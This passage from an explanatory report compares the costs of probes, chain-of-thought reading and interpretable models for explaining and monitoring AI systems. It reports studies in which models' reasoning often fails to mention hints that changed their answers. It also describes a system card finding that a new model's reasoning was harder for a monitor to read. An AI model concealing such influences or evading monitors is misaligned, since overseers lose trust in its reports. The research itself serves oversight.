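| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% |
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 6.18% |

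The selected probe's error was comparable to that of the two larger models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues say in one place that their probes performed better than language models. These figures support that claim for Flash-Lite but not for Flash or Pro, and the uncertainty is large.

The simple formula above had three times the error of Flash here, which was not good enough. The selected probe first passes each token's activations through a small neural network. It then averages the results over windows of ten tokens, weighting each token by how much the probe has learned it should count, and takes the highest average. With a hidden size of 5,120, a first layer of 100 neurons alone needs about a billion operations for 1,000 tokens, 200 times as many as the mean-pooled probe. An eight-billion-weight classifier would still need about 16,000 times as many operations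 as that layer. That may be why Kramár and colleagues report a saving by a factor of tens of thousands, while the formulas for simple probes imply a factor of millions.

The probe and the language model, Flash, both missed 8.6% of the short attack requests, but they differed in how often they flagged harmless ones. The probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate cybersecurity questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash. It did worse on short everyday requests, flagging 0.7% compared with Flash's 0.3%. In a million of those requests, that would be 7,000 false alarms instead of 3,000.

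### Training on long prompts

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, which can include whole code repositories. A mean-pooled probe works very badly on prompts this long because the average dilutes the score of any short passage. One solution is to include long prompts in the training data. When Kramár and colleagues did this, training cost 22 times as much.

The extra cost comes from memory. One layer produces 5,120 activations per token, each taking two bytes, so a million-token prompt produces about 10 gigabytes and a few hundred prompts fill several terabytes. Google's processors could not hold the full training set in memory, so the program had to keep moving data in and out.

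A better probe design made most of this unnecessary. The selected probe uses the highest-scoring window instead of averaging over the whole prompt, so it handled long prompts after training only on short ones. Its error was 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for a different probe trained on long prompts. Another design, found by an automated search that generated and tested about 2,500 candidates, reached 2.53% after training only on short prompts. The search adds to the set-up cost but not to the cost of each request.

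### Asking a larger model only when the probe is unsure

Kramár and colleagues also combined the two kinds of classifier in a cascade. The probe scores every request, and the system compares the score with two thresholds. It lets the request through if the score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. If the score falls in between, a language model decides. When requests cost about the same to check, the average cost per request is

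cost = c(probe) + q × c(language model)

where q is the share of requests that the system passes on. If q is 8%, a service with a million requests a day makes 80,000 calls to the language model, and the total cost is about one twelfth of checking everything with it.

The cascade with the lowest error passed 8% of requests to Flash and had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone. This is possible because the two make different mistakes. Passing more than 8% of requests to Flash raised the error, since the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong.

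Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. That figure probably describes a different setting, because that cost would mean passing on about 2% of requests. They do not report what share this cascade passed on, and for the lowest-error cascade they give 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The saving is large at any of these figures, but the improvement in accuracy is less certain because the error bars of most settings overlap.

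Google has used these findings to deploy probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. The error rates above all come from test sets, so they do not measure how well the deployed probes work.

### Probes at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese online-services company, uses a related method to detect personal information in text that its AI systems handle. Goodfire, the interpretability company that built the detector, reported that it costs 10 to 500 times less than using a language model for the same task, presumably depending on which model it replaces. Goodfire sells this kind of work, so an independent measurement would be more convincing.

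The detector is a probe that reads the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations. It therefore requires someone to have paid to train the autoencoder, and it takes more computation than an ordinary probe. Google DeepMind's team had generally found no advantage in this combination. This one commercial case shows that a company found the method cheap enough to use, but it does not overturn DeepMind's finding.

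### What happens when the model changes

A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between two models whose activations had the same size and found that the probes did no better than chance. An organisation that switches models may therefore have to collect labelled activations, choose a layer, fit a new probe and validate it. Fine-tuning the existing model can also make a probe less accurate.

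Computation is only a small part of this work. Refitting a probe to 3,175 examples takes one forward pass for each example and a short training run. Labelling them at two minutes each would take a specialist more than 100 hours. Whether the organisation has to repeat the labelling depends on what the probe detects. Google could reuse its labels, because a request for help with a cyberattack is still a request for help with a cyberattack when a different model receives it. If a probe detects whether the model's own answer is harmful or wrong, somebody will have to label the new model's answers, which will differ from the old model's.

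Bakker and Louizos propose a probe that can move between models without new labels. It describes each text by how closely its activations resemble those of 300 to 600 fixed example texts, called anchors. For anchor k, the program computes the angle

rₖ = arccos[ g(x) · g(aₖ) / (‖g(x)‖ × ‖g(aₖ)‖) ]

where g(x) joins the activations from all the layers into one long list, and g(aₖ) does the same for the anchor. Two models may have very different activations, but they often agree on which texts are similar. The probe therefore uses the angles as its inputs. To move it to a new model, an engineer only has to run the anchors through that model once.

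On average, the moved probes kept at least 85% of their performance above chance on each type of task. On BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts that often lead to harmful responses, the score fell from 0.949 to 0.864, where 0.5 is chance. On three models from other families, it was between 0.575 and 0.792, but these estimates are noisy because the models gave few harmful responses. A moved probe that predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem scored only 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained directly on that model scored 0.79, so the model's activations contained information that the moved probe did not detect.

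An organisation would need some labelled examples from the new model to notice such a failure, though fewer than it would need to train a new probe.

The portable probe also takes much more computation than an ordinary one. With 600 anchors and a model with 64 layers and a hidden size of 5,120, comparing every token in a 1,000-token text with the anchors takes about 390 billion operations. That is about 77,000 times as many as the mean-pooled probe needs, but only 2.5% of what a text classifier with eight billion weights needs. For an organisation that often changes models, the saving in specialists' time could easily justify the extra computation.

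### Whether a probe explains anything

An organisation can use a probe to detect one property, but not to learn why the model gave its answer. If Gemini refused a security engineer's request because of a high probe score, the score would mean that the request resembled the attacks the probe was trained on. The engineer would not learn which part of the request raised the score or how to rephrase it.

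Probes that use windows of tokens can offer slightly more, because they identify the window with the highest score. This feature attribution explains the probe's score, not the language model's answer. It can also point to the wrong words, because a token's activations depend on the text before it.

The low cost of probes is therefore not directly comparable with the cost of the explanation methods in the earlier sections, because a probe score is used to answer a different and much narrower question than a Shapley value. Sparse autoencoders come closer to an explanation because they can list the features that are active when the model produces an answer, including unexpected ones. The list is incomplete because the autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly, and like a probe score, it does not show what the model used to produce the answer.

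For many purposes, detection is enough. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise medical reports and trains a probe to flag summaries that are likely to contain an error. The computation would cost the hospital almost nothing, and clinicians would know which summaries to check first, though they would still have to read the original reports to find any mistakes.

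## A model's own written reasoning as a cheap explanation

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary words, unlike a probe, the other cheap source of information about a model. Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before the answer, and a user can ask any language model for a rationale afterward. Both are easy to obtain and anyone can read them, but neither necessarily matches what the model computed.

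### What the text costs

Suppose a model with 32 billion weights reads a 1,000-token medical report and answers a question about it. If the user then asks for a reason and the model writes 150 tokens, the reply adds about 9.6 trillion operations, or 0.15 forward-equivalents, provided the software has kept the activations for the report. LIME with 1,000 samples would need 1,000 forward-equivalents. Writing the reply takes more than 0.15 times as long as reading the report, because the model writes one token at a time and cannot use a graphics processor as fully as when it reads a whole document at once.

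A chain of thought is usually much longer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models, whose median reasoning length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. Writing 3,818 tokens takes nearly four times as much computation as reading the medical report. But organisations already pay for this reasoning because it tends to improve the answers, so also using it as an explanation adds no computing cost.

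The reasoning takes time to read. At three quarters of a word per token, 3,818 tokens are about 2,900 words, or about 12 minutes of reading. A clinician could read the medical report itself in three minutes. Raw reasoning is also hard to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, as less interpretable than summaries or after-the-fact explanations of it. A summary takes only a few more tokens to generate, but it may leave out the sentence that would have revealed a problem.

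### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

For a model M and an input x, the two kinds of text arise in a different order:

chain of thought: c = M(x), then y = M(x, c)

rationale: y = M(x), then e = M(x, y)

A model chooses each token based on all the text before it, so anything in the chain of thought c can change the answer y. The rationale e cannot, because the model writes it after the answer. The rationale may still be accurate, but the model has to reconstruct its reasons for the answer.

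Some chains of thought make no difference to the model's answer. An engineer can check this by replacing the chain of thought with three dots and having the model answer again. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the chain of thought to reach it.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared both kinds of text with feature attribution. They gave GPT-5-mini a passage, a question and the answer that one of three small language models had given. GPT-5-mini then had to predict that small model's answer to another question about the passage, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

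| Explanation | Gain, by model |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, from feature attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential word, from feature attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The attribution method alters the prompt, so it required many extra model runs. The rationale took almost no extra compute but helped much less than the best attribution. The chain of thought helped more than either.

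Much of that help was not specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24 points on Llama-3-8B's own answers and by an average of 18 points on the other two models' answers. The reasoning apparently helped mostly by giving GPT-5-mini information about the passage, such as whether it contained an answer.

### Self-explanations compared with SHAP

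*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared SHAP values with language models' own accounts of their predictions. Four open models, each with three to nine billion weights, predicted whether companies would go bankrupt, whether borrowers would repay loans and whether financial workers' licences would expire. Each model also labelled each feature's expected effect on the prediction as positive, neutral or negative.

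To find the actual effects, the researchers computed SHAP values for 250 rows of each dataset. They classed a feature as positive if its SHAP values rose with the feature's own value (a correlation above 0.1), negative if they fell (below −0.1) and neutral otherwise. They used permutation sampling, which takes approximately

calls = K × T × (M + 1) × B

where K is the number of rows, T the number of random feature orders, M the number of features and B the number of reference examples. Because every evaluation was a call to a language model, they limited T to four. With the 21 features of the loan data and five reference examples, each row still took 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls. That makes 110,000 calls for 250 rows, and about 1.32 million for all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The self-explanations took one call per feature.

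Averaged over the three datasets, the stated effects agreed with the SHAP values for 25% to 50% of the features, depending on the model. When the prompt also asked for a brief explanation, the range was 29% to 57%. Random guessing would give 33%. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based the stated effects on the features' names rather than on how they had used the features.

However, the models never explained a particular prediction. They answered a general question about each feature without seeing a row of data, so the comparison mainly tests their assumptions about the task. The SHAP values are also noisy because they use only four feature orders, and the percentages are based on 47 features. On the licence data, two of the four models predicted worse than chance, so they may not have used the features consistently.

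Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations of individual answers and got more favourable results. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differed in one or two features. A model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five predictor models then guessed its answer to the second case, with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated

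gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger, so its explanations contained some information that the other models could not infer from the answers.

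But 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved the car into the men.

### How often reasoning mentions a hint

Young tested whether the chains of thought of 12 language models mentioned a hint that had changed the model's answer. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another told the model it had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation, and a third presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted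 answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

It did so in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. The rate also depended on the type of hint. It was 79.4% for unauthorised access and 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer.

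These figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second procedure accepted any chain of thought that contained certain key phrases, and sent only the rest to a panel of three language models. Its overall rate was 82.6%. Its rate for the professor hint was 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from Claude. The models apparently often mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. Young's hints were also more explicit than those in an earlier study, which may have raised the rates.

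People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them to select one option, and a short answer would leave out the hint along with the rest of the reasoning.

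Claude's judgements cost $48.99 in total, or about half a cent each. This does not make faithfulness cheap to check in a deployed system, because Young had planted the hints and knew what to look for. An organisation would not know which detail of a loan application had influenced its model. To find out, it would still have to pay for an attribution method, removing details and running the model again.

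In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to think of arguments for option B, which might then lead it to choose B. The reasoning would be incomplete, but it would still contain part of the cause. The researchers applied the three-dots test to chains of thought in which three small models had not mentioned a hint. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one about 60% did, so the models had used the reasoning in those cases.

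They also found that repeated attempts can reveal a hint. With the professor hint, the chance of a mention in at least one of 16 attempts was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

The 90% figure says little about any single explanation. If each attempt mentions the hint with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of 16 does so with probability

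1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

which is 89% even if p is only 13%. Someone who read one chain of thought would then miss the hint 87% of the time, and generating 16 would cost 16 times as much. An incomplete chain of thought can still help a bank check whether an argument for refusing a loan is sound. It cannot reassure the bank that the model ignored the applicant's postcode.

Readers can also misunderstand how a model used its reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took reasoning about simple maths problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it depended on the removed one. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick which of four sentences the later one depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

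The task is somewhat artificial. In one example, the correct choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, with no mathematics in it. The participants might well have been able to judge whether the solution was correct, but they could not tell which sentences the model had relied on to write the next ones.

### The cost of keeping reasoning readable

Developers cannot assume that a new model's written reasoning will be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, saw either Astra's chain of thought alone, its actions and final outputs alone, or everything. The monitor then answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer or which steps it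 had taken to solve a problem. OpenAI compared the monitor's answers with the known facts.

With only the chain of thought, the monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and sometimes almost none. In several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length. In other tests the gap remained, because a change to the task had shifted Astra's answers but its reasoning gave grounds that seemed unrelated to the change. With only the actions and outputs, the monitor did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, so an outside measurement would be valuable.

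Shorter reasoning saves computation, so a developer may have to pay to keep it informative. One option is to use a smaller model that reaches the same accuracy by reasoning for longer. Some researchers call the extra computation a monitorability tax. Counting only the reasoning, it is roughly

tax = 2 × P(small) × L(long) − 2 × P(large) × L(short)

where P is the number of weights and L the number of reasoning tokens. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights solves a problem in 800 tokens, and a model with 30 billion weights needs 4,000. The large model performs 160 trillion operations and the small one 240 trillion, so the longer reasoning costs 50% more. These numbers are invented. OpenAI's tests support the assumption that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, but they do not show how large the tax would be.

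Monitoring the reasoning costs money too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors for signs of misaligned behaviour in all external use of Astra that involves tools, at a "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. A monitor as large as the model would need about as many operations to read a chain of thought as the model needed to write it. A smaller monitor would be cheaper but might miss more.

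Developers may also find it more efficient for models to write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorable reasoning. Without such a standard, a company that spent money to keep its models' reasoning readable would have to compete with companies that did not.

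## Whether an interpretable model must be less accurate

An organisation could avoid most of the computation in the previous sections by choosing a model that people can follow directly, such as a scorecard or a short list of rules. People can see why such a model rejected a loan without running it a thousand times. Many practitioners, including some of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees, expect these models to make more mistakes, whereas post-hoc methods leave a model's predictions unchanged. An organisation that believes in this trade-off will therefore train the most accurate model it can, then either add post-hoc explanations or do without.

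The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against this belief in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. One of her examples of the myth is a 2016 chart by DARPA, the American defence research agency, which shows explainability falling as accuracy rises but contains no data and has no units on its axes. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues also call the trade-off "specious" in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020).

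The belief that interpretable models are less accurate can sustain itself, because people who expect such a model to fail do not build one and so never measure the difference. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning do not try to build one. Rudin adds that universities train researchers in deep learning but not in interpretable methods, and that standard software offers little help with them. Deep learning is also convenient. Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that an engineer can quickly get an accurate image classifier by adapting an existing network.

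Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations themselves. She argues that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, the organisation could use it instead of the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and nobody knows which cases those are. This objection is strongest against explanations that approximate the model with a simpler one, and weaker against a gradient or an exact Shapley value, which correctly describes a narrower aspect of the model's behaviour.

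### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin's argument starts from the fact that a bank's records are finite. Several quite different models may fit them about equally well, and the records cannot settle which is best. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

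R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

The set contains every model f in the family F whose average error on the training data, L(f), is within a small margin θ of the error of the best model, f̂. If f̂ is wrong in 10% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong in at most 11% of cases. Rudin argues that a large and varied set probably contains at least one model simple enough to read.

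Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of all the models in F. If a share r of F belongs to the Rashomon set, the chance that at least one of m simple models does is about

1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

If 500 simple models were a random sample of all possible models, and a fraction r of all possible models were accurate, the chance that at least one of the simple models is accurate would be 99% if r is 1%, but only 5% if r is 0.01%. The researchers acknowledge that real scorecards are not a random sample, so these figures show only why the size of the set of accurate models matters.

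They also prove a result that does not need random sampling. Suppose that some simple model's error on new data is within γ of the lowest error L* that any model in F could achieve. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

training error of the best simple model ≤ L* + γ + b × √(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

where n is the number of training cases and b is the largest possible error on one case. With 10,000 cases, γ of one percentage point, b of 1 and ε of 5%, the last term is 1.2 points. The best simple model's training error is then at most 2.2 points above L*.

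Nobody can check the starting assumption in advance, because it concerns errors on data nobody has yet. Semenova and colleagues suggest testing it indirectly by running several standard algorithms and seeing whether they perform about equally well. If they do, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also treats the size of the set as a useful but indirect sign.

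Semenova and colleagues then fitted decision trees of increasing depth, or polynomials of increasing degree, to 52 public datasets. In every case the training error fell at first and then levelled off, so adding complexity reduced it little further. This supports Rudin's argument for data of that kind, although a tree deep enough to reach that level of error may still be too large for a person to follow.

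### Tables

Rudin makes her strongest claim about datasets whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or number of previous arrests. She writes that when such data is carefully prepared, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a list of rules. The table shows her main examples.

| Task | Readable model | Compared with | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
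| Failures in New York's electrical grid | Models with few features | Other algorithms on the same fixed data | At most 1% |
| Loan defaults, FICO data | Additive model | Black-box models with explanations | None |
| Rearrest, Broward County, Florida | Three rules | COMPAS | Similar rates of both kinds of error |

The second example comes from a 2018 contest by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. FICO asked entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted a generalised additive model instead and won a prize. Such a model has the form

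z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature affects the score. The curve for income might rise steeply up to £40,000 and then flatten, which a scorecard with a single weight for income cannot represent. Rule of Thumb, the method that explains a model from its past predictions, fits the same type of formula to another model's behaviour. Here the formula itself makes the predictions, so the curves describe the model exactly.

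An additive model can lose accuracy when features matter only in combination, a case that Rule of Thumb also misses. Modellers can add a term fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) for a pair of features and display it as a heatmap. A table with 20 columns has 190 possible pairs, so modellers have to choose a few to keep the model readable.

COMPAS, in the third example, is commercial software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. It needs more than 130 items of information. The three-rule model uses only age, sex and previous offences. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences.

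People also make fewer mistakes when using a simpler model. If clerks mistype 1% of the items, the chance of at least one error among 130 items is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. But the comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about deep learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin notes that people could probably read it if its owner published it. She relies on other studies for the broader claim that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predict rearrest about equally well.

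The New York project suggests that readability can even improve accuracy. The data included repair tickets written in free text and records of cables from the 1890s. Choosing a different algorithm changed the results by at most 1%, but reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were created. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Post-hoc explanations can sometimes reveal such problems too, as the heatmap for raised cheeks did at Organization B.

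Finding a good simple model can be difficult. An algorithm called CORELS produced the three rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list of rules could take longer than the age of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS mathematically excludes most lists without trying them, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

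A related algorithm, RiskSLIM, builds scorecards with whole-number points between −10 and 10. Before using RiskSLIM, one of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a medical scorecard by hand. One RiskSLIM scorecard for rearrest has five items about age and previous arrests, each worth 1 or −1, so a judge could work out the risk without a computer. A total of 1 means a 50% risk, and a total of 2 means 73%.

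Using an interpretable model therefore shifts much of the expense from computing explanations to building the model. Rudin accepts that building one takes more computation and expert time, and that many organisations lack people with the right training. She considers the effort worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, where a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

### Images

The argument about simple models is hard to extend to images. A pixel, unlike a column in a table, has no fixed meaning, so a short list of rules about pixels would classify X-rays very badly. One of Semenova and colleagues' conditions for a large Rashomon set to contain a simple model is that every complex model has a simple model close to it. Short rules about pixels do not meet that condition, so millions of different networks could classify X-rays equally well without any of them being readable.

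Rudin therefore uses a different standard for images. Experts usually explain a visual judgement by pointing to parts of the picture, so she asks for a network that does the same as part of its computation. In a prototype network, the last stage compares parts of the image with typical parts of training images and computes

score of class c = Σⱼ wⱼ × sⱼ

where sⱼ is the similarity between prototype j and the part of the image that resembles it most, and wⱼ is how strongly that prototype counts towards class c. Suppose the head of a bird in a photograph resembles a sparrow prototype with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2, and its throat resembles another with a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 1. Together they add 2.3 to the score for that sparrow.

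Training requires only a species label for each photograph, because the network finds the prototypes itself. Rudin reports that prototype networks are harder to train than the ordinary networks they came from but have been "approximately as accurate", which could still mean a gap of a percentage point or two. The network computes the similarities with ordinary convolutional layers, so a birdwatcher can see that it matched two heads but not whether it matched them by colour, outline or lighting.

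Concept bottleneck models make a different part of the computation readable. One stage, φ, estimates the chosen concepts, and a second, ψ, turns them into the output:

c = φ(x), then y = ψ(c)

For an X-ray, the concepts in c might include fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. If ψ is a weighted sum, a radiologist can see how much each concept contributed to the result, correct a wrong concept, and recalculate. But φ is an ordinary deep network, which nobody can interpret.

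Labels for a concept bottleneck model are much more expensive than for a prototype network, because the standard version needs a label for every concept on every training image. At five seconds per label, marking 20 concepts on 750,000 X-rays, the size of Annalise's training set, would take more than 20,000 hours. The model also loses accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Developers can add unlabelled concepts to recover that accuracy, but then part of the explanation relies on concepts that have no names.

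Training can also recover accuracy in a way that makes the explanation misleading. The network may use the exact value of a concept to pass on unrelated information, which researchers call concept leakage. For instance, an estimate of 0.61 for "fluid around the lung" could mean that the X-ray came from one hospital, and 0.62 that it came from another, though a radiologist would see almost no difference between the two. A concept bottleneck model that matches an ordinary network's accuracy is therefore convincing only if someone has also checked what information its concept values carry.

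### Language models

Text falls between tables and images, because simple interpretable models are accurate enough for some text tasks but not others. A model that counts words may be good enough to sort customer complaints, but no short list of rules can produce a useful summary of a medical report. Developers who want an interpretable language model have instead put readable parts inside a large network or restricted how its neurons connect.

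Guide Labs, an AI company, took the first approach with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they inserted a layer of concepts just before the model chooses a token. The score of a possible token y is

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W) + ε · W

W is the list of weights for token y. The first sum covers named concepts, each with a strength kᵢ and a direction Kᵢ. The second covers concepts the model found without labels, and ε is what neither sum captures. If "legal language" has a strength of 2 and its direction multiplied by W gives 0.5, it adds 1 to the score of a word such as "plaintiff". Sparse autoencoders produce similar lists of features, but researchers fit them to a finished model, whereas Steerling uses its concepts to produce the output.

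The company could not have paid people to label over a trillion tokens, so it used software that collected tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and labelled the text. Training Steerling took 7.6 × 10²² operations, close to the minimum estimate for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of sparse autoencoders. Building concepts in from the start therefore need not take far more computation than a large project to find them afterwards. But it produces a new model, so it does not help an organisation explain a model it already has.

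Steerling's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so some or all of the gap could be due to that difference rather than to Steerling's use of concepts.

Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer. They report that the layer increased error by a small, fixed amount, regardless of the amount of computation. They also expect the layer to make up a smaller share of the parameters in larger models. It accounted for about 89% in a model with a ten-million-parameter backbone and 4% in Steerling, and would account for less than 1% in the largest models. However, the developer is assessing its own product, and the models in the paired comparison were much smaller than Steerling. The researchers used the small models with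 the concept layer to predict an error of 2.61 for Steerling, but its actual error was 2.72.

Steerling is also only partly readable. The formula divides up the last step exactly, but an ordinary transformer computes the strengths kᵢ. Guide Labs still uses Integrated Gradients to show which words in the prompt mattered. It links an answer to training data by looking up similar passages, because calculating the passages' actual influence would take too much computation.

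OpenAI tried the second approach, restricting the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a person to trace.

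The researchers then looked for the smallest part, or circuit, of each model that could perform one of 20 simple tasks. One task, closing a quotation with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, needed only 12 components and nine connections. One component detected a quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a later layer copied that information to the end of the text. Across the tasks, these circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall error.

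Gao and colleagues also used the circuits to predict mistakes. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected it to fail on long lists, which would dilute the signal. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights and finds that a substantial share of the non-zero ones have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models.

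Gao and colleagues estimate that their interpretable models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply whole tables of numbers, so the zeros scattered through these models' weights save little time. If an ordinary model's answer costs one cent, an equally good answer from one of these models would cost between $1 and $10. The upper figure is about what it would cost to explain each of the ordinary model's answers with 1,000 LIME samples, and the organisation would pay it even for answers that nobody wanted explained.

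Each of the three circuits that the team examined closely also took a researcher about a day of work. The researchers say sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with connections that translate between the two, hoping to explain the ordinary model. So far they have only preliminary results on simple tasks.

### Training an ordinary network for cleaner explanations

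Developers can also keep an ordinary network and train it so that post-hoc explanations work better. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2023) did this in *SCAAT* for saliency maps, which often highlight scattered pixels that have little to do with the object in the picture.

During training, their method uses gradients to find the pixels that matter least in each image. It then searches for small changes to those pixels that alter the output as much as possible, and trains the network to minimise

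classification error + λ × (difference between the outputs for the original and altered images)

The network learns to ignore the unimportant pixels. If it gives a wrong answer on an altered image, the method changes fewer of that image's pixels next time. Otherwise the method changes more.

The search takes four extra gradient steps by default, which makes training take about 2.5 times as long. With one step, training takes 1.4 times as long and the maps are slightly less concentrated. Neither version adds computation when the trained network makes predictions. The table shows how the default method affected performance. The figures are accuracies, except for the tissue images, where Xu and colleagues measured how often a network ranks a positive image above a negative one.

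| Images | Network | Ordinary training | SCAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 91.0% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 90.4% | 90.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 68.7% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 74.4% | 73.8% |
| Lymph-node tissue | ResNet-18 | 92.8% | 93.3% |
| Lymph-node tissue | VGG-16 | 93.5% | 93.9% |

The networks lost 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points on everyday photographs and gained about half a point on medical images. The differences are small enough that some may be due to chance.

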